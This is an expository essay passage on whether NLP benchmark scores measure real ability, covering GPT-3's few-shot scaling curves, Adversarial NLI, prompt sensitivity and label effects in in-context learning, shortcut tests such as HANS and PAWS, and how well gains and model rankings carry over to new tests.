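Readers of the GPT-3 paper soon disagreed about what its graphs implied for larger models. Critics of few-shot prompting thought that scores on many tasks, including WiC, Adversarial NLI and most of the reading tests, had nearly stopped improving by 175 billion parameters, and that larger models were unlikely to catch up with fine-tuned ones. Defenders replied that scores on several tasks, including RTE and Round 3 of Adversarial NLI, had improved little or not at all until a sudden jump at one of the larger models. They thought a flat curve might mean only that the models were still too small.

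Results on QuAC, a reading test with conversational questions, show why the critics were pessimistic. GPT-3's score rose from 40.9 to 44.3 when its size increased from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, while the best fine-tuned model scored 74.4. If every thirteenfold increase in size added another 3.4 points, matching the fine-tuned model would take a model about ten billion times larger than GPT-3.

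The critics also suspected that many of the supposed jumps were noise, and they were right to distrust the smallest tests. Accuracy on CB, another NLI task in SuperGLUE, rose from 66.1% to 82.1% at the largest model size, but CB has 56 development questions, so the jump amounts to nine answers. Other jumps are too large to be noise. On BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes/no questions, accuracy stayed at about 70% from 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters and then reached 77.5%. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters, 55.5% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion.

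The improvement looks sudden partly because of the model sizes Brown and colleagues chose. Each of the smaller models is about two or three times the size of the one before, but the largest, at 175 billion parameters, is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, at 13 billion. A steady improvement would also look like a jump across that gap, so nobody could tell whether the Round 3 score had risen suddenly or gradually. Nor could anyone extrapolate a trend from a single score above chance.

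GPT-3's results on LAMBADA had already given reason not to read too much into a period of little progress. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when that requires reading the whole passage. Before GPT-3, doubling a model's size had raised the record by only 1.5%, and some researchers had concluded that adding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples, and to 86.4% with examples showing that the answer should be exactly one word.

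The argument about curves rested on a disagreement about what few-shot scores measure. The leading critic admired language models and thought even the much smaller GPT-2 had a real, if unreliable, command of language. He thought that fine-tuning was a better way to bring out what a model knew, and that a low few-shot score might reflect the prompt more than the model. This view found some support on WiC, where one user reported closing half of the gap to fine-tuned models by rewriting the prompt, with no training. If that is right, GPT-3's score of 49.4% was partly due to the prompt's failure to convey the task, and the flat curve is weaker evidence about its grasp of word senses than either side had assumed.

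The critic later stood by most of his objections, but he admitted that he had mistaken few-shot prompting for a demonstration, when OpenAI meant it as a practical way to use a model. His forecast that people would always prefer fine-tuning was wrong. Most people now use language models by prompting them, although developers first train the models further to follow instructions.

### What Adversarial NLI could measure

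RoBERTa scored 20 to 25% on the later rounds, which is below chance and means some feature of the questions was leading it to particular wrong answers. The smaller GPT-3 models scored at chance, so their results gave no evidence that the same features misled them or that they understood the questions. A model's score can therefore rise from RoBERTa's level to chance without the model learning anything about inference.

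The test sets omit every hypothesis that RoBERTa handled correctly, so GPT-3's seven-point lead over chance does not measure its general ability at NLI either. GPT-3 might have done much better on the omitted hypotheses, or it might have failed on them too, as GPT-3's trouble with RTE suggests.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The linguist in the study by Williams and colleagues disagreed with the official label for 3.3% of the questions in Round 1, 2.5% in Round 2 and 2.2% in Round 3. Other questions had more than one defensible answer, and a few have gone out of date. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis says that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment because the hypothesis was written in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that reasons correctly from today's date would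 be marked wrong. Errors on this scale cannot explain a score of 40%, but they would matter when comparing models that get nearly everything right.

### Scores after GPT-3

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six newer models on Round 3. Three were from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and three from the French company Mistral. The models had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and they answered by choosing a lettered option. They did poorly with no examples in the prompt. A single example helped a great deal, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. With examples, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, so they almost certainly beat 48.3%, the best fine-tuned score when GPT-3 came out. None exceeded 70%, although the best models reached 80 to 90% on some other NLI benchmarks.

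This counts against the prediction that few-shot prompting would stay behind the fine-tuned models of 2020. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model the cues in Adversarial NLI's training data, so the newer models must have acquired most of the necessary ability in pretraining. Leakage is hard to rule out completely, because nearly every question shared at least one run of eight words with the pretraining text that Madaan and colleagues examined, which left too few clean questions for a reliable comparison. They thought the overlap came mainly from the publicly available passages and did not believe it had raised the scores.

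The results also suggest that GPT-3's problem was not simply its size. Madaan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it along the way with four examples in the prompt. On Round 3 it began to improve after about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model had used only about two thirds of GPT-3's computing power when it overtook BERT:

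$$\frac{6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (500 \times 10^9)}{3.14 \times 10^{23}} \approx 0.67$$

The difference could come from more training text per parameter, better text or a better prompt. Reading only from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had suggested as the cause, cannot have been the main obstacle, because the Llama models also read that way.

On this benchmark, the defenders were right that a flat curve could turn upwards, but size was not the only cause. Among the three Llama models, which had trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones still did better. The 70% ceiling is weak evidence about current systems, because the models answered at once, without written reasoning or the additional training that developers now give to nearly all their products. Most of the mistakes that remained at 70% were probably not labelling errors, since the linguist had rejected only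 2.2% of the Round 3 labels, although some will have been on questions with several reasonable answers.

Even a perfect score would not show that newer models are hard to fool, because the questions target the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. It would be more direct to have new writers try to fool a current model and compare their success rate with the original writers'. Nie and colleagues designed the procedure so that researchers could add a round whenever models did well on the earlier rounds.

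## Whether prompting without training avoids shortcuts

Brown and colleagues had hoped that prompting would avoid annotation artifacts, because a few dozen examples and fixed weights give a model little chance to learn a dataset's quirks. In 2021 and 2022, several groups found that scores depended heavily on prompt details that should not matter, and that models could pick up accidental patterns from as few as eight examples. Even so, a large prompted model lost less accuracy than smaller fine-tuned ones when a familiar shortcut stopped working.

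A score that changes with the prompt is not evidence of a shortcut on its own, and a model can follow a shortcut whatever the wording of the prompt. BERT, for example, answered "entailment" whenever the words in the two sentences matched, and it would still do so if the prompt were reworded but the two sentences stayed the same.

### Frequent, recent and common answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in GPT-3's prompt and asked it to label new ones as positive or negative. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. With one pair of examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

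They traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the prompt. On a test of factual recall, half of its answers repeated one of the four it had just seen, when only a quarter should have. It also favoured answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. Finally, it favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On a set of texts divided equally among 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

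Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by asking the model to label an input with no content. With one negative and one positive review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and so 38.2% of being negative. An unbiased model would give 50% to each. The user then divides the probabilities for every real review by these figures:

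$$\text{score}(\text{label}) = \frac{p(\text{label} \mid \text{review})}{p(\text{label} \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Suppose GPT-3 rates a new review 55% positive. The score for "positive" is 0.55/0.618, or about 0.89, and the score for "negative" is 0.45/0.382, or about 1.18, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, the procedure raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

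With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy at classifying news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On RTE, accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.4%, so a skewed threshold explains little of GPT-3's weakness at comparing sentences.

These biases can lower a model's score, whereas annotation artifacts such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in SNLI inflate it. A model that keeps repeating the last answer in its prompt scores lower on a balanced test than its knowledge would allow. Zhao and colleagues therefore warned that earlier tests may have underestimated what language models know.

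### Example order and hidden labelled data

Larger models were less sensitive to the order of the examples in the prompt on some but not all easy tasks. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with up to 24 orders of the same examples. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 points for the 175-billion-parameter one. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

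Lu and colleagues found no order of examples that worked well for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between GPT-3's 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions was 0.05, so how well an order worked with one version barely predicted how well it worked with the other. With most of the bad prompts, the model gave one label far too often. Calibration raised average accuracy, but the variation between orders remained large. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that orders that work well in general are hard to find.

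Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected to how researchers chose prompts. Brown and colleagues, for example, had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve GPT-3's accuracy on labelled development questions. A person with only five labelled examples could not do that, so the term "few-shot" was misleading.

To estimate the advantage, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on facts such as where Dante was born. They had about 12 phrasings for each kind of fact and tried to choose the best using only five solved examples. In one method, they hid each example in turn, prompted the model with the other four, and measured the probability the model gave to the hidden answer. The prompts they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an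 average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. Using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly help the smaller models they tested this on.

Published few-shot scores therefore overstated what a user with only a few examples could expect. This matters less for the claim that prompting avoids artifacts, because choosing one of 16 prompts conveys at most four bits about the labelled data ($2^4 = 16$). Four bits are enough to pick a phrasing that suits the model, but far too few to teach it which words go with which label.

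### Wrong labels in the examples

A model could learn a dataset's cues from the examples in its prompt only if it used the pairing of inputs and labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) tested whether models do this by replacing the labels in the examples with random ones. They used 26 datasets and six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two ways of scoring the answers. With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points.

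Other changes to the examples reduced scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly indicated the kind of input text, the possible answers and their format, and that the model already had whatever it used to match inputs to labels.

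Their finding partly supports Brown and colleagues' argument, because a model that ignores how the prompt pairs inputs with labels cannot learn from those pairs to associate "nobody" with contradiction. It also implies that a few-shot score mostly measures what the model acquired in pretraining, which could include shortcuts.

Averages hid a good deal of variation, however. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) describes similar tests with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 17 classification datasets. The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ as the percentage of correct labels $s$ changed:

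$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

In their own set-up the slope $\beta_1$ was 0.309. On a task with two labels, random labelling leaves about half the examples correctly labelled, so by this estimate it would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. On other datasets wrong labels made almost no difference, often because the model could hardly do the task even with correct ones. Averaging over such datasets makes correct labels look unimportant.

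Larger models also use the labels in the prompt more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a Google paper, reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that always followed the reversed labels would score close to 0%, and one that ignored them would score as usual. On average over six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about chance.

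The same researchers replaced the labels with meaningless ones, such as "foo" and "bar", so that models could not rely on their meaning. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while the largest lost little. On RTE, two earlier versions of OpenAI's Codex did no better than chance, and the latest scored above 80%. By contrast, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models given reversed labels gave the reversed label only 52 to 53% of the time on two sets of film reviews, about the rate expected from chance.

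Further training can change this behaviour. PaLM models that Google had trained to follow instructions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but their accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were reversed. They seem to have relied more on the labels' ordinary meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning such models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of their ability to follow reversed labels.

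Larger models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt complicates the case for prompting. Small models avoided picking up accidental patterns in the examples largely because they learned so little from them. A model that can learn from its prompt that "foo" means negative can also learn a coincidence. In one Inverse Scaling Prize task, every good bet in the examples happened to win, and larger models learned to judge bets by their outcomes.

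### Instructions that had nothing to do with the task

People can often do a task from a description alone, and supporters of prompting hoped that models would use instructions in the same way. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this with more than 30 templates for natural language inference. One sensible template asked whether we are "justified in saying that" the hypothesis is true. Others described the wrong task, either a related one, such as judging whether the hypothesis paraphrased the premise, or an unrelated one, such as recognising sports news. One in five of the irrelevant templates contained a statement that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

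The table gives median accuracy on RTE with 16 examples. T0 and T0++ are versions of Google's T5 that other researchers had trained on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions. GPT-3 was given the examples in its prompt, while the other three models were trained on them, so only the first column shows prompting without training.

| Text added to the question | GPT-3 | T5 | T0 | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
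| Sensible instruction | 65.3% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| Irrelevant remark | 61.0% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| Related but wrong task | 65.0% | 59.6% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| Unrelated task | 61.7% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 80.5% |

Across the models, irrelevant remarks worked about as well as sensible instructions, while the results for misleading ones were mixed. For GPT-3, the differences were within the normal variation between prompts. The models were much more sensitive to the answer words than to the instructions. When a smaller model, ALBERT, had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower.

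These results are weak evidence of shortcuts. Sixteen solved examples already show what the task is, so following them over a conflicting instruction is reasonable. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the sensible instructions. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored about 53%, because nearly all the sentences were grammatical. However, other bad prompts did reduce its score to chance, and on average it did significantly better with sensible ones.

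Webson and Pavlick considered the possibility that the models were never reasoning about entailment, in which case instructing them to do so could not help. They thought this unlikely because their preliminary tests on HANS had gone reasonably well. But those tests used ALBERT after training on a few RTE examples, so they provide little evidence about GPT-3.

### Prompted models on HANS and PAWS

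HANS tests reliance on shortcuts more directly. In 2022 the Microsoft and Nvidia team behind Megatron-Turing NLG reported results on it with prompting alone. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed at chance however many examples the team put in its prompt. Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, reached 70.2% with two examples.

The first two examples helped partly by showing the format. The model gave the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", a combined probability of 70% without the examples and almost 100% with them. The examples also reduced its strong preference for one of the answers. When both examples were entailed pairs, accuracy rose to 73%. Two entailed pairs give no evidence about when an inference fails, so this gain must have come from correcting a bias towards "False". With more examples and a threshold shifted to correct for the remaining bias, the model reached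 78.6%.

Megatron-Turing's 78.6% on HANS is about what RoBERTa-large scores after fine-tuning on MultiNLI (77% and 82% in two studies), though Megatron-Turing has some 1,500 times as many parameters. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings by comparing results on HANS itself, so the objection about hidden labelled data applies to this score.

The team normally drew the examples in the prompt from different sentence templates than the one it was testing. With these prompts, adding examples beyond the first few made most versions of the model worse, and only the version with the most pretraining could benefit. When the team allowed examples from the same template, adding more raised accuracy substantially. Fine-tuned BERT had similarly depended on which templates it had seen. The team concluded that a large model could use grammar without fine-tuning but still relied on word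 overlap by default, and that prompting was not "an automatic solution" to overfitting on narrow data.

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* by comparing results on ordinary tests with results on counterexample tests. They prompted code-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, with 16 random examples from MultiNLI or Quora Question Pairs, and compared it with models fine-tuned on the same two datasets.

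| Test | BERT-large, fine-tuned | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | code-davinci-002, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

The prompted model's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points from MultiNLI to HANS, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa and 14.8 for BERT. These figures make all three models look more robust than they were, because chance is 33% on MultiNLI and 50% on HANS. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, the prompted model fell by about 16 points, RoBERTa by 29 and BERT by 37. The prompted model still fell least, but mainly because it scored lower on MultiNLI to begin with, and RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on HANS.

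Results on PAWS, which contains near-identical question pairs, are stronger evidence for prompting. The prompted model scored more than 30 points higher than both fine-tuned models. On yes/no questions that experts had edited to change the answer, the prompted model scored 5.5 points lower than on the originals, while a smaller RoBERTa model scored 15 points lower.

One reason to expect prompting to avoid shortcuts is that a prompt contains few examples. By McCoy and colleagues' count, only about 2,400 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs have full word overlap, so a prompt with 16 random pairs has roughly a one in ten chance of containing any. A typical prompt therefore gives a model no information about overlap, whereas fine-tuning rewards it thousands of times for using overlap.

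Si and colleagues compared a large prompted model with small fine-tuned ones, but larger models often do better on these tests after fine-tuning too. Researchers would have to prompt and fine-tune the same model to find out how much of the advantage came from prompting.

Si and colleagues also found a model learning a shortcut from its prompt. They used BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ambiguous questions give too little information, so the right answer is a neutral one such as "Cannot be determined", while its clear questions contain the answer. With a mix of both kinds among the prompt's eight examples, code-davinci-002 was right on 96.8% of the ambiguous questions and 76.0% of the clear ones. When all eight examples were ambiguous, it scored 99.9% on the ambiguous questions but only 13.2% on the clear ones. The rule "always give the neutral answer" fitted every example in the prompt, just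 as position had fitted every picture in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons.

When the examples instead answered the ambiguous questions with stereotypes, accuracy on those questions fell to 2.6%. Adding an instruction to treat people equally and choose the neutral answer when in doubt brought it back up to 96.6%, but accuracy on the clear questions fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. A shortcut in a prompt is easier to remove than one in a model's weights, because the user can change the examples.

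### Wording in 2026

In October 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Brittlebench* how much small changes to a question affect newer models. They added typos and stray spaces, padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks, inserted material such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. In checks by a language model and human experts, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows the average number of points models lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most damaging change of each type. The prompts contained no solved examples.

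| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Romanou and colleagues took these results as evidence against the view that scale solves the problem. Scale does appear to help in some cases. The larger Llama models were much less sensitive than the small one to padding and added material, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell least on average. But GPT-5's score fell more on average than that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and it might have done better with more. Typos lowered every model's score by at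 least six points. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, which matters on leaderboards where small differences decide the order.

The researchers also split the variation in a model's answers into two parts. One comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and the other from the same question getting right and wrong answers in different versions:

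$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two models each answer ten versions of 100 questions and both score 80%. The first gets the same 80 questions right in every version and the other 20 wrong. The second gets every question right in eight versions and wrong in two. The total variance is 0.16 for both, but it comes entirely from the questions for the first model and entirely from the wording for the second. For some real models, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. That is an upper limit, because the researchers ran each version once and some answers might have changed even with the same wording.

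This measure would not detect most of the shortcuts that earlier researchers had found. A model that answered "entailment" whenever the words matched would give the same wrong answer to a HANS question regardless of the padding around it. All of its variance would come from the questions, so the measure would rate it as perfectly stable, but it would rate a model as brittle if that model interpreted every question correctly and made errors only when typos were added.

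## Whether gains on weak benchmarks carried over to new tests

Accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 72% with ESIM in 2017 to 90% with RoBERTa in 2019, and much of the dispute was about whether RoBERTa had only become better at exploiting the dataset. If so, it should do no better than ESIM on new questions or differently built tests. If the gain was real despite the weak test, RoBERTa should still score higher than ESIM on other tests, even if both models score lower there than on MultiNLI.

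The gain could also be partly real. Suppose a score on the old test rises by $\Delta A$ points because the newer model is more able and by $\Delta S$ points because it uses shortcuts better. If a fraction $k$ of the shortcut gain survives on a new test, then

$$\text{gain on the new test} = \Delta A + k\,\Delta S$$

If a newer model gains 10 points on a weak benchmark, 4 from ability and 6 from shortcuts, it should gain only 4 on a new test with none of the old cues. On a new test with all the same cues, it gains the full 10, so researchers can't tell from the result how much of the gain was real. Where the shortcut gives wrong answers, as in half of HANS, relying on it lowers the score, and the newer model may even do worse than the older one. This is a simplification, since ability may count for more on one test than on another, but researchers learn little from a new test unless it breaks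 the old shortcuts.

### Fresh questions for old benchmarks

In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by selecting part of its text. By 2020 the best models scored over 40 F1 points higher than the first baseline. Researchers had spent almost four years choosing models partly by their scores on the same questions, which can inflate scores even on a test without artifacts.

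Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, collected four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, using passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The workers who wrote the questions had the same instructions and interface as SQuAD's original writers, so little changed except the source of the passages. Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new tests without retraining them. The table gives F1 scores for four of these models and for people.

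| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

Models scored about the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on the old ones, and XLNet's score fell no more than people's did. Years of reusing the test set had not noticeably inflated the results. On questions from the other sources, models' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points (New York Times), 14.0 (Reddit) and 17.4 (Amazon).

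The models ranked in nearly the same order on SQuAD and the Amazon reviews, with BERT-large eighth on both. In a linear fit, SQuAD scores explained 89% of the variance in Amazon scores, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon. Part of that steepness is probably a ceiling effect, because a model close to 95 on SQuAD has little room to improve there. Even so, the gains clearly did not disappear when the text changed.

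SQuAD was much more misleading about how models compared with people. XLNet matched the human baseline on SQuAD but scored ten points below it on Amazon reviews. The human baseline was demanding because the researchers answered the questions themselves after 500 practice examples. Differences in answer type, grammar or required reasoning explained little of the drop in the models' scores.

These results count against the idea that models had merely adapted to particular questions or to Wikipedia. They are weaker evidence about annotation artifacts, because $k$ may have been close to 1. The workers wrote their questions while looking at the passage and tended to reuse its words, so a model that relied on matching words could have improved on all five tests.

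Four years later, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used a similar design to look for leaked questions. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. The leading models' accuracy fell little or not at all. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have memorised, so its GSM8K score was too high but mostly reflected real ability.

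### Tests built in different ways

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared a more varied set of tests in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* They took 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, each a combination of architecture and training procedure, and trained and tested each one separately on 32 question-answering benchmarks. The study shows whether a method that works better on SQuAD also works better elsewhere, not whether a model trained on SQuAD can answer other kinds of question.

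They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of approaches ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, and $D$ is the number ranked in opposite orders. Among six benchmarks with human-written questions, $\tau$ ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, so about 85% to 97% of pairs kept their order. NaturalQuestions is especially informative because its questions come from search logs, and the people who typed them had not seen the passage, so they could not have copied its wording as SQuAD's writers did. Even so, $\tau$ between the two benchmarks was 0.84.

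Liu and colleagues then built a test that required no comprehension, since each passage was 150 random words. To make a question, they took the words around the answer, replaced some with related words, moved others and dropped a few. The ranking of approaches without pretraining on this test closely matched their ranking on SQuAD. Two tests can therefore rank approaches similarly because both reward loose word matching, so similar rankings alone are not evidence of comprehension.

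Pretraining helped a great deal on SQuAD but gave no advantage on the random words, so its gains on SQuAD must have come largely from something other than this kind of matching. In a second artificial test, built from a database of facts, a model had to recognise, for example, that NASA is a space agency. Pretraining helped there, and the overall ranking was again close to SQuAD's. On bAbI, a set of computer-generated stories, however, most approaches scored either almost perfectly or close to chance, so their scores could not reproduce the SQuAD ranking.

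A sceptic could still object that each approach was trained on every benchmark, so it could learn the artifacts of each one. An approach might have done better on all of them just by being better at finding patterns, including accidental ones.

Counterexample test sets address this objection better, and their results were mixed. The hundred BERT runs with nearly equal MultiNLI scores differed widely on HANS. Among the smallest BERT models, gains on MultiNLI brought almost no gains on HANS, as expected if those gains were illusory. But from BERT-medium to RoBERTa-large, a 10-point gain on MultiNLI accompanied a 30-point gain on HANS. On PAWS, the larger pretrained models did no better than a BERT without pretraining. Whether a gain carried over depended on the shortcut and on the range of models compared. Newer prompted models also improved on the third round of Adversarial NLI, which was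 built to defeat RoBERTa.

### A common factor in the scores

Later studies compared many more models and kinds of test. If each benchmark mainly rewarded its own shortcuts, a model's score on one should be a poor guide to its score on another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 pretrained models on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. A single sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%.

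Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models' scores to predict, accurately, how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. They published other forecasting formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that these also made good predictions for newly released models. An artifact in a multiple-choice test is unlikely to help an agent finish a task, so these forecasts are better evidence of real gains than agreement between similar tests.

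*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, reports a comparable result. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, then compared this score with the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take people. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Some of the tasks may resemble the benchmarks, but to succeed a model must finish the work rather than choose between written answers.

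Other analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

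A common factor need not be a single underlying ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives three reasons why the correlations may be inflated:

- Early models are bad at almost everything and later ones good at almost everything, so any two abilities that improved over the same years will be correlated.
- Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.
- Developers know the main benchmarks and try to do well on them.

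Krakauer also found that, on four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after developers began to emphasise extended reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so the fall may be due to chance.

Model size accounts for some of the agreement between task scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 tasks. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that a model's parameter count could predict. This drop is consistent with the scaling hypothesis that larger models should be better at many things. But larger models may also be better at finding shortcuts, and the correlations cannot separate the two effects.

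Different tests can also share artifacts. According to Namjoo and colleagues, HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so a model could use answer length to identify false answers on both tests.

Preparation for the tests also complicates the comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied models whose developers had used knowledge of the test tasks during training, though not necessarily the test questions themselves. On MMLU, newer models seemed to outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for this preparation.

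In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI, before and after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own training data. Before fine-tuning, the average $\tau$ between benchmarks was 0.52, so about a quarter of pairs of models changed order from one benchmark to another. After fine-tuning, $\tau$ rose to 0.76 and one component explained 86% of the variance. Models that had predicted text better before fine-tuning tended to score higher afterwards, which supports the use of prediction loss as a measure of progress. But fine-tuning on MultiNLI also teaches a model MultiNLI's artifacts, so the study cannot show how much of the shared component is ability at the intended tasks.

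Scores may not carry over to a new test even when rankings carry over perfectly. If every model lost 20 points, the order would stay the same, but a claim that the best one had reached human level could become false. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the same distinction for image recognition, where model rankings carry over well between datasets but accuracy does not.

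Rankings of models with close scores are also unreliable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed which questions counted towards the score on five benchmarks. The overall rankings stayed similar, with $\tau$ of at least 0.90. But on four of the five, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other swapped places. A long rise in scores can therefore be informative even when the top model's lead over the next one is not.

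### Evidence from unsolved problems

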